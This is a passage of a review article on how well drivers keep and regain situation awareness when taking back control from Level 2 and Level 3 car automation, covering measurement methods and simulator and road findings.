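# Driver situation awareness and takeover safety in Level 2 and Level 3 automated driving: the effects of age, experience and working memory

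## What must the driver do at Level 2 and Level 3, and what is situation awareness?

Situation awareness in driving means perceiving what is in the road scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People driving manually update it more or less continuously because steering and braking depend on it. Cars that steer and control their own speed remove that need for long stretches of a journey. When the automation fails or reaches a limit, the driver must regain full awareness, sometimes within seconds. Psychologists and engineers have studied this return to manual control, called the takeover, for more than a decade. They want to know how quickly drivers recover their awareness, whether recovering it makes them safer, and why some people manage better than others. Possible explanations they have examined include age, driving experience and working memory.

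### Who steers, who watches and who responds

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). SAE and ISO, the international standards body, jointly issued a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021). It divides driving into subtasks such as steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events. The level depends on whether the driver or the system performs each subtask.

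At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and it detects what is on the road only as far as those tasks require. The driver does the rest, and must watch the road all the time and intervene without being prompted. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, for example in dense motorway traffic. The driver may do something else but must take over when the car requests it. In a chart of the levels, SAE (2022) states the Level 2 duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features" and the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive".

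| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car |
| Watching the road | Driver, all the time | Car |
| What starts a takeover | The driver notices a problem, or the feature switches off | A takeover request, or a fault the driver can feel |
| Time to respond | None guaranteed | At least several seconds after a request |
| If the driver does nothing | Some cars brake to a stop | The car may stop in its lane, or on the shoulder if it can |

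Drivers are expected to perform these duties but may not. ISO and SAE International state explicitly that a driver who neglects the road while using a driver-assistance feature still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so in a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features, the driver's duties can change during a trip.

### Two kinds of takeover

A Level 3 takeover normally begins with a request for the driver to take over. In one example from ISO and SAE International, a radar sensor fails and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver gets ready. In another, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and the driver takes over to steer around it. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches the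 hazard or the system's limit. The definition is no more exact than "at least several seconds", which leaves manufacturers, regulators and experiment designers to decide the length.

At Level 2, the driver may get no signal to take over. The joint text describes a camera failure in a simpler, Level 1 steering feature, where a message appears on the centre console just as the steering support stops, and the driver must resume steering immediately. A Level 2 feature can also fall short briefly because of the limits of its design, which ISO and SAE International do not count as a system failure. The car may give no warning of such a lapse, so the driver has to watch the road and notice that the car is not doing what it should.

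So a Level 2 driver needs situation awareness before a problem starts, while a Level 3 driver can, in principle, develop it after the takeover request. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about one level from an experiment on the other. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because even at Level 3 the driver should feel some faults, such as a burst tyre, and take over without a request.

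### What is on sale in late 2026

Level 2 systems are now common. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies for the British government, lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples already on the market. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

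Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 in Europe and the United States. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that two makers offered it in Germany at the start of the year, BMW at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes-Benz at up to 95 km/h. Both have dropped it from their updated flagship saloons. BMW told BMWBLOG and other media that demand was too low for the system to be profitable. The assistance features described in *The new BMW 7 Series*, BMW Group's announcement of the model it launched in July, are Level 2, with hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h in many European countries. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in late November that BMW was continuing to develop Level 3.

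Mercedes-Benz had also sold its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States, where it was limited to 40 mph and to California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, steers through city traffic from one address to another, but the driver remains responsible throughout. Mercedes-Benz lists it as available first in China and later in the United States. Early access in some Californian cities was due to begin in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Mercedes-Benz calls the system "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level. The reviewers for the Department for Transport warn that such labels can confuse people about what the driver must do.

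China, by contrast, is cautiously introducing Level 3 cars. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and Xinhua reports that a pilot fleet of one of them had covered more than 150,000 km on designated routes by mid-October 2026. Global Times reports that a second batch of approvals is in preparation (*Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

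Few members of the public, then, can have received a real Level 3 takeover request in traffic, and researchers mostly stage these requests. Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* that most research on driver state uses simulators, where dangerous situations are safe to test, but that simulators may miss some of what happens on a real road.

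### Situation awareness in one scene

The concept of situation awareness developed in military aviation. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined it in 1988 and published a full model in 1995, which most driving studies use as their starting point. The model has three levels: perception of the elements in the surroundings, comprehension of what they mean for the person's goals, and projection of what they will do next. These levels are also numbered, so "Level 2" in this literature can mean either partial automation or comprehension, and it is safer to refer to the levels by name.

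Suppose a driver is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) on a motorway. A car has stopped in the same lane, 180 metres ahead. In the next lane, another car is 40 metres behind the driver and travelling at 144 km/h (40 metres per second).

Perception means seeing both cars. One is visible through the windscreen and the other in a mirror, so the driver may notice the first and miss the second. Comprehension means realising that the car ahead is standing still, which is hard to tell at a distance, and that the next lane is not free even though it looks empty from the front. Projection means estimating where the cars will be over the next few seconds. The time-to-collision with the stopped car is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is 180 ÷ 30, or six seconds. The faster car is gaining at 10 metres per second and will draw level in four seconds, so a driver who changes lane after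 three seconds will pull out ten metres in front of it. Braking is the better choice, but the driver must be braking hard within a little under four seconds, because the car needs about 64 metres to stop at a firm 7 metres per second squared.

A driver who has perceived only the stopped car might well swerve, quickly and skilfully, into the path of the other one.

Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean the knowledge a driver has of the situation. Looking, listening and reasoning are ways of getting that knowledge, and they can fail. For example, a driver can look straight at a stopped car and not register that it has stopped. Critics have also pointed out that people use the concept circularly. An investigator infers from a driver's bad response that the driver lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain the response. Researchers can avoid this by testing what drivers know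 separately from what they do, although this is difficult.

### A takeover, step by step

If the same driver is reading on a phone in a Level 3 car, and the car issues its takeover request 180 metres from the stopped vehicle, the time budget is six seconds.

The driver first has to leave the non-driving task by putting the phone down and turning their attention away from the text, which may stay in mind for a while. Next the driver looks at the road, probably straight ahead at first; checking the mirror takes another glance. The driver then has to understand what they see, recognising that a shape in the lane is a stationary car and that the mirror shows a reason not to move over. The driver decides to brake and presses the pedal. Finally, the driver has to bring speed and lane position back under steady control, since a hurried first input is often too strong or too weak.

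Real takeovers are less orderly than this. Hands may reach the wheel while the eyes are still searching. Some drivers will brake at the alert before they have understood anything, which would happen to be right in this scene but might cause a rear-end collision in another. A quick reaction is therefore poor evidence that a driver understands the situation, and neither the reaction nor the understanding guarantees that the driver will handle the car well afterwards. Studies of takeovers have to measure reaction, understanding and car handling separately, although people often repeat the findings as if all three were the same thing.

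At Level 2, the takeover sequence starts without an alert. An attentive driver is already looking at the road, has no phone to put down, and may have understood the scene well before the car gets close. But the driver has to realise that the car is not going to brake, which is difficult while it still might.

### Out of the loop

Manual driving is a loop in which the driver sees where the car is heading, turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects. Each correction gives the driver new information about the road and how the car is behaving. When automation takes over the steering and pedals, the driver no longer makes these corrections and tends to pay less attention. A driver is "out of the loop" when they are neither controlling the car nor keeping track of what it and the surrounding traffic are doing.

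Level 3 permits this. Level 2 requires something in between, which researchers sometimes call being "on the loop": the car steers, and the driver keeps watching as closely as if steering. People are not good at this because vigilance declines during long monitoring with little to do, and a system that works well for hours gives the driver little reason to stay alert. The system may also show too little of what it has detected for the driver to judge whether it is working properly. The review for the Department for Transport found lower attention and awareness among drivers using Level 2 than among people driving manually. Its evidence on workload and engagement was mixed, so describing Level 2 drivers as merely underoccupied would be too simple.

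Some writers use the same phrase for the slow loss of manual skill in people who rarely drive by hand. That is a separate problem, and glancing at the road will not fix it.

### Working memory, and why drivers might differ

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it over a few seconds. In the scene above, the driver has to remember the car in the mirror while looking at the one ahead, and combine the information about both.

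Working memory capacity is how much information a person can hold and process at once. It is a fairly stable trait, which psychologists measure with tests such as remembering a series of items while solving small problems in between. Working memory load is how much of that capacity a task is using at a given moment. A difficult phone call raises a driver's load without changing their capacity. The driver can reduce the load by ending the call, but can do little about their capacity during the drive. An experiment in which drivers perform a memory task during automation tests the effect of load, so it does not show that people with low capacity are worse at takeovers.

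Age, experience and working memory may each affect a takeover, but at different steps. Older people tend to process information and move more slowly, which could delay the glance to the road, the decision or the braking. Driving experience should help most with understanding. In Endsley's model, people who have met many similar situations recognise the pattern and know what usually follows, so they have less to work out and rely less on working memory. It is less clear whether practice at manual driving carries over to takeovers, since experience with the automation is another kind of practice, and someone who has driven for forty years may have none. Greater working memory capacity could make it easier to piece together the scene from several glances, or to keep some track of the road during another task. The three characteristics are also related, since a driver of seventy has usually held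 a licence far longer than one of twenty-five and will on average score lower on tests of working memory.

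## How are situation awareness and takeover performance measured?

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they ask drivers what they know or infer it from where they look. Takeover performance is easier to record because a simulator logs every movement of the wheel, the pedals and the car. It is harder to decide which of these measurements show whether a takeover was good or bad.

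### Freezing the scene and asking questions

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the driver about the scene. The experimenter knows where every vehicle was, so can mark each answer right or wrong. Questions should cover only what matters to the task, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, and the test detects differences better when the experimenter pauses the simulation at random times than when they ask all the questions at the end.

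Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, gave a version of the test to 18 young drivers who watched eight-second traffic clips. The experimenter froze the scene when a participant pressed a key or clicked a mouse to take over. A perception question asked for the speed limit, a comprehension question asked which direction the danger came from, and a projection question asked what the driver should do next. But another "projection" question asked which vehicle was closest at the moment of takeover, which is about the present. Questions like this make separate scores for the three levels of awareness less distinct.

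SAGAT depends on memory, and a driver may know where a car is just long enough to avoid it, then be unable to report it. The method also requires pausing the scenario, which is impossible in real traffic and, in takeover research, interrupts the process being studied. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, report that one team decided against SAGAT because the interruptions might themselves bring drivers back into the loop.

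Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, had people watch six dials with moving pointers. Participants scored low on the freeze questions, and their scores were only weakly related to their performance. A year earlier, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, had cited a sound body of research in which SAGAT scores were related to task performance. Watching dials is very different from taking over control of a car, so the 2018 result does not settle the question for driving.

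In an alternative called the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer the questions while they continue the task. This avoids the pause, but answering adds to a busy driver's workload.

### Asking drivers to rate themselves

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), drivers rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is

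awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

A driver with totals of 14 for understanding, 12 for demand and 9 for supply would score 14 − (12 − 9), or 11. The ratings are easy to collect, even in a real car, and drivers usually give them after the drive.

People cannot report what they failed to notice, and the formula can make this weakness worse. A driver who never saw the fast car in the mirror may rate the scene as undemanding, which raises the score.

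In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) used a simpler self-rating. Participants in a simulated Level 3 car played Tetris and rated their awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds. The researchers trained a model on data from 44 people to predict these ratings from eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal details. Its predictions correlated 0.78 with the ratings. However, the model predicted higher awareness for people who looked more often at the game, and lower awareness for people who looked more often at the centre of the road. Avetisyan and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, but perhaps drivers who felt aware of the situation were more willing to play. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to treat a driver's confidence as a measure of what the driver knows.

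### Rebuilding the scene from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people short animated clips of motorway traffic from the driver's seat. After each clip, participants placed cars on a map of the road and marked whether each one was faster than their own car, slower or moving at the same speed. A program paired the placed cars with those in the clip so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible. The researchers then calculated errors in the number of cars, their positions and their speeds.

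In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the exercise with 32 people and added hazards. They measured position error on a scale from 0 percent, a perfect reconstruction, to 100 percent, the error from placing every car at the position of one's own. The average error was 47 percent.

Rebuilding the scene gives more detail than answering a few questions, and it distinguishes a driver who missed a car from one who misjudged its speed. But it still depends on memory, and participants must also turn a view through the windscreen into a view from above, which some people may find hard for reasons unrelated to driving. The total error also counts a harmless car far behind the same as one about to overtake. Lu and colleagues therefore added a local measure in the 2020 study of whether the participant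 had placed a car in the next lane within 15 metres of their own.

### Where drivers look

Eye trackers avoid both the pause and the memory test. One method uses latent hazards, which are places where something dangerous could appear but hasn't yet. If a parked lorry hides part of a pedestrian crossing, a driver who glances at the edge of the lorry has probably anticipated that someone might step out. Such glances are one of the few direct measures of projection. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) used latent hazards to compare drivers after a takeover with people who had been driving manually throughout. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV did similar work in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*. Researchers using this method must decide beforehand which places count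 as hazards, and they cannot be sure that a driver who looked at the right place understood why it mattered.

Other gaze measures summarise how drivers spread their attention. Stationary gaze entropy is calculated from the share of time a driver spends looking at each of several areas:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent on area i, and the sum runs over all the areas. If the driver looks at only one area, H is zero. Splitting the time equally between two areas gives 1 bit, and splitting it equally between six gives about 2.58 bits, the maximum for six areas. A driver who spends 85 percent of the time on the road ahead and 3 percent on each of five other areas has an entropy of about 0.96 bits. The formula ignores the order of the glances and which areas they fall on, so a driver who stares at the dashboard can have the same entropy as one who stares at the road.

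In *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024) tested stationary gaze entropy on 48 drivers, who each went through eight simulated Level 3 takeovers. They divided the view into the road centre, three mirrors, the dashboard and everything else. After each drive they asked two SAGAT questions, which together gave a score from 0 to 2 in half-point steps. They compared these scores with gaze entropy in three periods: the ten seconds before the takeover request, the time from the request until the driver perceived the hazard, and the time from then until the end.

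The relationship was statistically significant only in the last period, when entropy explained 94.9 percent of the variance in awareness scores. But the statistics show that Ding and colleagues fitted the line to just five points, evidently one average for each possible score. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between drivers, so we cannot infer from this figure how well entropy would reveal one driver's awareness. The entropy values for the best and worst scores also differ by only about 0.1 bits, roughly the change when the driver in the example above looks at the road 83 percent of the time instead of 85. And since the relationship appears only once the driver has perceived the hazard, it could not be used to warn the driver in time.

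### Predicting awareness from eye movements

Zhou, Yang and de Winter combined many eye measures to estimate situation awareness. They used recordings from the 2020 rebuilding experiment, in which 32 people each watched 33 clips, and turned the errors in number, position and speed into a single awareness score from 0 to 1. They then trained LightGBM, a program that improves its predictions by adding decision trees one after another, to estimate the score from eye movements and pupil size.

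With eye data alone, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.719 with the real scores and a typical error of 0.121. Linear regression had a correlation of only 0.361, but its error was 0.126. XGBoost, another program, had a slightly larger error than linear regression but a reported correlation of 0.691. Zhou and colleagues ran LightGBM and XGBoost in different software from the other models, so the correlations may not be comparable. Judging by the errors, the best version was only slightly more accurate than linear regression.

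The predicted score rose with more looks at the rear-view mirror and fell with more looks at the road. That makes sense for a task in which people had to remember cars on all sides. It does not justify telling drivers to look at the road less, because the participants were watching clips on a monitor and did not have to steer.

Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used no awareness test. They built their score from pupil area, the duration of eye movements and how long the eyes rested on one spot, all measured in the five seconds before the takeover request, while participants watched videos or read and sent messages. The score helped to predict how soon 27 drivers pressed a takeover button, but it may reflect the task on the screen more than the drivers' knowledge of the road. Wan and colleagues describe it as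 a proxy. Researchers keep trying to develop a camera-based measure because one that worked would be valuable for monitoring drivers in production cars.

### Timing the takeover

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers. They divide the process into orientation, when the driver turns from the non-driving task to the road; initiation, when the driver decides and begins to act; and execution of the manoeuvre. Researchers time different events in this process, and several of them could be called a "reaction time". In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, summarised by Lu and colleagues (2017), drivers took an average of 0.5 seconds to look away from the non-driving task, 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and about three seconds to check a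 mirror.

Takeover time normally means the time from the request to the first real steering or pedal input. The most common thresholds are a two-degree turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed to 10 percent of its range, but Cao and colleagues list ten definitions, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10 degrees per second, the 10-degree threshold gives a takeover time almost a second longer than the 0.25-degree threshold, a large difference in a field where researchers report effects in tenths of a second. Another 30 papers recorded when the driver switched the automation off, which the driver can do by pressing a button, without steering or braking.

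### Measuring how well the driver handles the car

The table shows the main measures of takeover quality and how many papers in the review by Cao and colleagues used each one.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | Smallest value between the request and the end of the manoeuvre | 17 |
| Variability of lane position | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position | 19 |
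| Variability of steering | Standard deviation of the steering wheel angle | 11 |
| Steering reversals | Number or rate of turns one way followed by an equal turn back | 8 |
| Collisions | Number of crashes | 7 |

Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The calculation holds both speeds constant, so each value is the time left before a collision if the driver does nothing more.

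Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) issues a takeover request 125 metres from a stationary car. The time-to-collision is 125 ÷ 25, or five seconds. The driver starts braking one second later, at a steady 5 metres per second squared, when the gap is 100 metres and the time-to-collision is four seconds. After another second, the car has slowed to 20 metres per second with 77.5 metres left, and the time-to-collision is near its minimum of about 3.9 seconds. It then rises as the car slows further, and the car stops 37.5 metres from the stationary car.

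Another driver steers into the next lane without braking and clears the blocked lane four seconds after the request. By then the gap has shrunk to 25 metres, so the minimum time-to-collision is one second.

The braking driver did much better on this measure alone. But that driver may have wrenched the wheel from side to side and drifted towards the edge of the lane, or forced a van behind to brake sharply, while the other driver may have checked the mirror and changed lanes smoothly. The other driver would then score better on steering measures despite the shorter time-to-collision. Time-to-collision with the car ahead would also miss the danger from the van.

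Lane measures have their own catch. The standard deviation of lane position is

SDLP = √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ÷ (n − 1)],

where each yᵢ is one of n recordings of the car's sideways position and ȳ is their average. It measures how much the car weaves around its own average path. A driver who holds a steady course with two wheels almost on the line therefore gets an excellent score, and researchers need the average or maximum distance from the lane centre to find the fault. A proper lane change, on the other hand, counts as a large deviation unless they leave it out. Steering variability has the same problem, since avoiding an obstacle requires the driver to turn the wheel.

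Collisions matter most, but most simulated takeovers end without one. Crash counts also don't show whether a driver avoided a collision comfortably or by luck, so researchers need the other measures, even though they indicate danger less directly.

### Fast, right and unaware

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that drivers busy with another task quickly looked back at the road and put their hands on the wheel, but took longer to process the traffic situation and then kept to their lane less well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites this and other studies as evidence that reaction time alone is a poor measure of takeover quality.

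A correct decision does not prove that the driver was aware of everything that made it correct. In the 2020 clip study, some scenes had a stopped car ahead and another car blocking the left lane, so the correct response was to swerve right. In 31 percent of the 90 cases where participants chose this response, they then omitted the blocking car from the map. Participants who wrongly chose to brake in the same scenes placed a car on the left 74 percent of the time.

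Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Participants may also have seen the car and forgotten it, since they had up to 15 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and rate the danger before they began rebuilding the scene. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Whether greater awareness leads to safer takeovers is a separate question, and a weak correlation between awareness and safety could be due to poor measurement as well as to the drivers.

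### The lack of standard measures

Cao and colleagues conclude that inconsistent names and calculations make it hard to compare studies directly. One paper in their review used "reaction time" for the start of a manoeuvre, and another used it for the moment the driver's hands reached the wheel. Descriptions of the awareness measures also vary. Avetisyan and colleagues describe SART as a rating by trained observers, although people normally use it to rate themselves.

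Some researchers now take several measures from the same drivers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) assesses awareness, spare mental capacity, reaction time and takeover quality separately across nine simulated scenarios. This at least shows where the measures disagree, which cannot be seen when one study reports only reaction times and another only lane positions.

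Differences in how studies measure situation awareness limit what we can say about individual drivers. In *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, Tan and Zhang (2025) reviewed 34 studies and identified 23 influences on awareness during takeovers, which they sorted into four groups: the task and the automated system, the traffic situation, the individual driver, and the non-driving task. Age, driving experience and working memory all belong to the individual group. Thirty-four studies provide limited evidence about 23 influences, especially if one team tests memory for a frozen scene and another counts glances at the mirrors.

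## How much awareness do drivers lose under automation, and how long does it take to regain?

Drivers generally know less about the road when the car steers than when they do. At Level 2, they are supposed to keep watching the road, but their attention partly drifts, and the loss of awareness tends to grow during the drive. At Level 3, a driver may have been reading for several minutes and can lose almost all awareness of the road. Experiments suggest that such a driver needs to look at the road for about seven or eight seconds to regain it, although the figure depends heavily on what researchers count as awareness.

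### What Level 2 drivers miss

The review for the Department for Transport bases its finding of lower attention and awareness at Level 2 on 19 studies, including ten with real cars and seven in simulators. In a simulator study by Ebadi and colleagues, drivers anticipated fewer hazards with a Level 2 system switched on than when driving manually. Madigan and colleagues found that drivers using Level 2 took longer to start indicating before a lane change, probably because they first had to check the traffic and the state of the system.

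Eye movements also suggest that drivers lose awareness under automation. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time in manual driving and 64 percent with the automation on. Tesla owners whom Shutko and colleagues followed in everyday driving looked at the road 89 percent of the time while Autopilot was engaged. The two studies may define "the road" differently, so the drop within Morando's study is more informative than the difference between the studies.

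To test whether drivers take in what they see when their eyes wander, Jalal Eddine and colleagues asked 27 people, with an average age of 26, to drive a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with Level 2 automation. Participants passed ten billboards on each drive, each with a brand logo, and afterwards took a surprise memory test that mixed those 20 logos with 15 others. Under automation, they were more likely to look at the billboards and more likely to recognise the logos later, so they had evidently taken in some of what they saw. But the road was straight and there was no car ahead in their lane, so there was little else to look at. Drivers might keep more of their attention on the road in busier traffic.

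Drivers using automation do not seem to notice that they are losing awareness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which they rated their situation awareness higher than manual drivers rated theirs, but travelled further before reacting to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The extra distance could be due to slow reactions as well as late recognition, but neither fits the drivers' confidence.

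### How vigilance declines during a drive

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention over a long period. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) measured it during a 40-minute drive in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. Participants watched for cars stopped at junctions and pressed a button when one had stopped in a dangerous position, a hazard the automation could not detect. The 22 participants were all young adults, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. By the end of the drive, they detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. They also described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

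Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study of 60 drivers. The researchers varied how often stopped cars appeared and whether drivers could predict which side of the road the next one would be on. Drivers missed more hazards when the cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side. They detected hazards better in the first ten minutes than in any later ten-minute period, and the later periods did not differ significantly from one another.

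These results support the explanation that vigilance declines because constant monitoring is hard work and wears drivers out. The reviewers for the Department for Transport mention another explanation, that drivers have too little to do and stop making an effort. If that were the whole story, giving drivers more to watch should have helped, but they did worse. Whether drivers are bored or exhausted matters because it determines whether they need more to do or less.

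However, the task was far denser than real driving. A stopped car appeared in fog every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second. The 30 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real hazards Level 2 drivers miss. Boredom may also matter more on a quiet motorway than it did in this task.

People also tire when they drive manually, so isolating the effect of automation requires a direct comparison. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, compared the two using the same kind of hazard task. As the drive went on, drivers using automation became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms, while manual drivers raised fewer.

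*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues) reports a similar pattern on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both manually and with the Level 2 system on, while responding to a detection task. Their performance on the task fell more over time with the automation on. The task measures how ready drivers are to respond to a signal, so it doesn't show how many traffic hazards they would have missed.

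### Why simulator and road studies disagree

Findings on workload and engagement are less consistent. Most of the 14 workload studies in the review for the Department for Transport showed little or no difference in mental effort between Level 2 and manual driving, though some showed more effort at Level 2 and some showed less. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload overall, but drivers using Level 2 were more likely to look away from the road and to do non-driving tasks. Drivers may therefore be making as much mental effort as in manual driving while directing less of it to the road.

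Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, because response times alone cannot show whether a driver is overworked or bored. In the standard detection response task, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Vasta and Biondi explain that slower responses normally indicate a higher workload, since a busy driver has little attention to spare. But they also cite a 2018 study in which Biondi's team took worse responses during Level 2 driving as a sign of lower workload. In a later road study, the team interpreted the same kind of decline as a loss of vigilance.

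The setting may also affect engagement. Several teams tested drivers on real roads and found them about as engaged at Level 2 as in manual driving, while the teams that found lower engagement used a mixture of roads and simulators. Drivers may stay more engaged on a real road than in a simulator because a mistake on the road can hurt someone. However, the drivers who stayed engaged on the road were also new to the automation, so its novelty may have held their attention. The teams that found lower engagement also relied on drivers' own reports, while most of the others used measures such as brain activity. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference is due to the road itself.

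Studies also differ in the length and timing of the drive. Ahlström and colleagues found that Level 2 made drivers on a Swedish motorway sleepier at night but had little or no effect by day. Stapel and colleagues found no difference in sleepiness on Dutch roads, but their 16 participants drove for only ten minutes at a time. Cabrall (2016) found that simulator and road studies of driving vigilance differed greatly in their instructions and conditions, and that neither overlapped much with the classic tasks in which psychologists had observed vigilance to decline.

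Small samples also make the results harder to interpret, because a study with 16 drivers can easily miss a real effect. The decline in vigilance over time is better supported than the findings on workload, because researchers have found it both in a simulator and on the road.

### How non-driving tasks change what Level 3 drivers know

A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road altogether, so how much awareness they lose depends largely on what they do instead. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three tasks in a simulated Level 3 car. Eighteen drivers listened to music, watched an entertainment video, and read news while summarising it aloud. They did each task once on a motorway and once in a city, and each drive ended with a takeover request.

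Drivers reported the lowest awareness with the news task. They also paid more attention to the screen and less to the road than with music, especially in the city. This makes sense, because summarising news requires reading, speaking and a good deal of thought. But Liu and colleagues asked drivers to rate their own awareness rather than testing it.

The reaction times are weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests. Liu and colleagues conclude that summarising news led to the longest delays. In the city, however, drivers were slowest after the video. Invalid recordings also left only 12 or 13 drivers in each comparison. The paper gives the differences as Cohen's dz, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences:

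| Comparison of reaction times | Size of difference (dz) |
|---|---|
| City slower than motorway | 0.68 |
| News slower than music | 0.50 |
| Video slower than music | 0.33 |
| News slower than video | 0.09 |

With 12 drivers, the effect size dz has to be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Only the difference between city and motorway driving is that large.

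Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, used a more objective test and found no harm from non-driving tasks. The 21 drivers averaged 20.6 years old. During automation they played solitaire on a tablet, read on it, held a mock phone call or did nothing in particular. Six seconds before each hazard, a voice told them to take over and a picture showed what the hazard was. Eye tracking then recorded whether the drivers looked at the hazard.

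| Task during automation | Time looking away from the road | Mental demand rating | Hazards noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitaire | 51.2 s | 54.5 | 95.7% |
| Reading | 47.8 s | 65.5 | 95.7% |
| Phone call | 16.2 s | 70.9 | 92.0% |
| No task | 11.5 s | 29.4 | 91.7% |

The differences in hazards noticed were not significant. Drivers found the phone call the most mentally demanding task, even though they looked away from the road far less during it than when reading, so watching a driver's eyes is not enough to judge mental demand.

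Knodler and colleagues conclude that six seconds is enough for drivers to regain awareness of their surroundings. However, the picture must have helped by showing drivers what to look for, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment without it. Scores were also close to 100 percent, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment used automation without a task as its comparison, so it does not show that drivers regained the awareness they would have when driving manually.

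Drivers can detect some hazards with very little situation awareness. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that how long drivers had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard straight ahead. They suggest that such hazards capture attention automatically. This is unlikely to apply to a fast car approaching from behind or a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, because drivers have to search for or anticipate these hazards.

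### Eight seconds to match a manual driver

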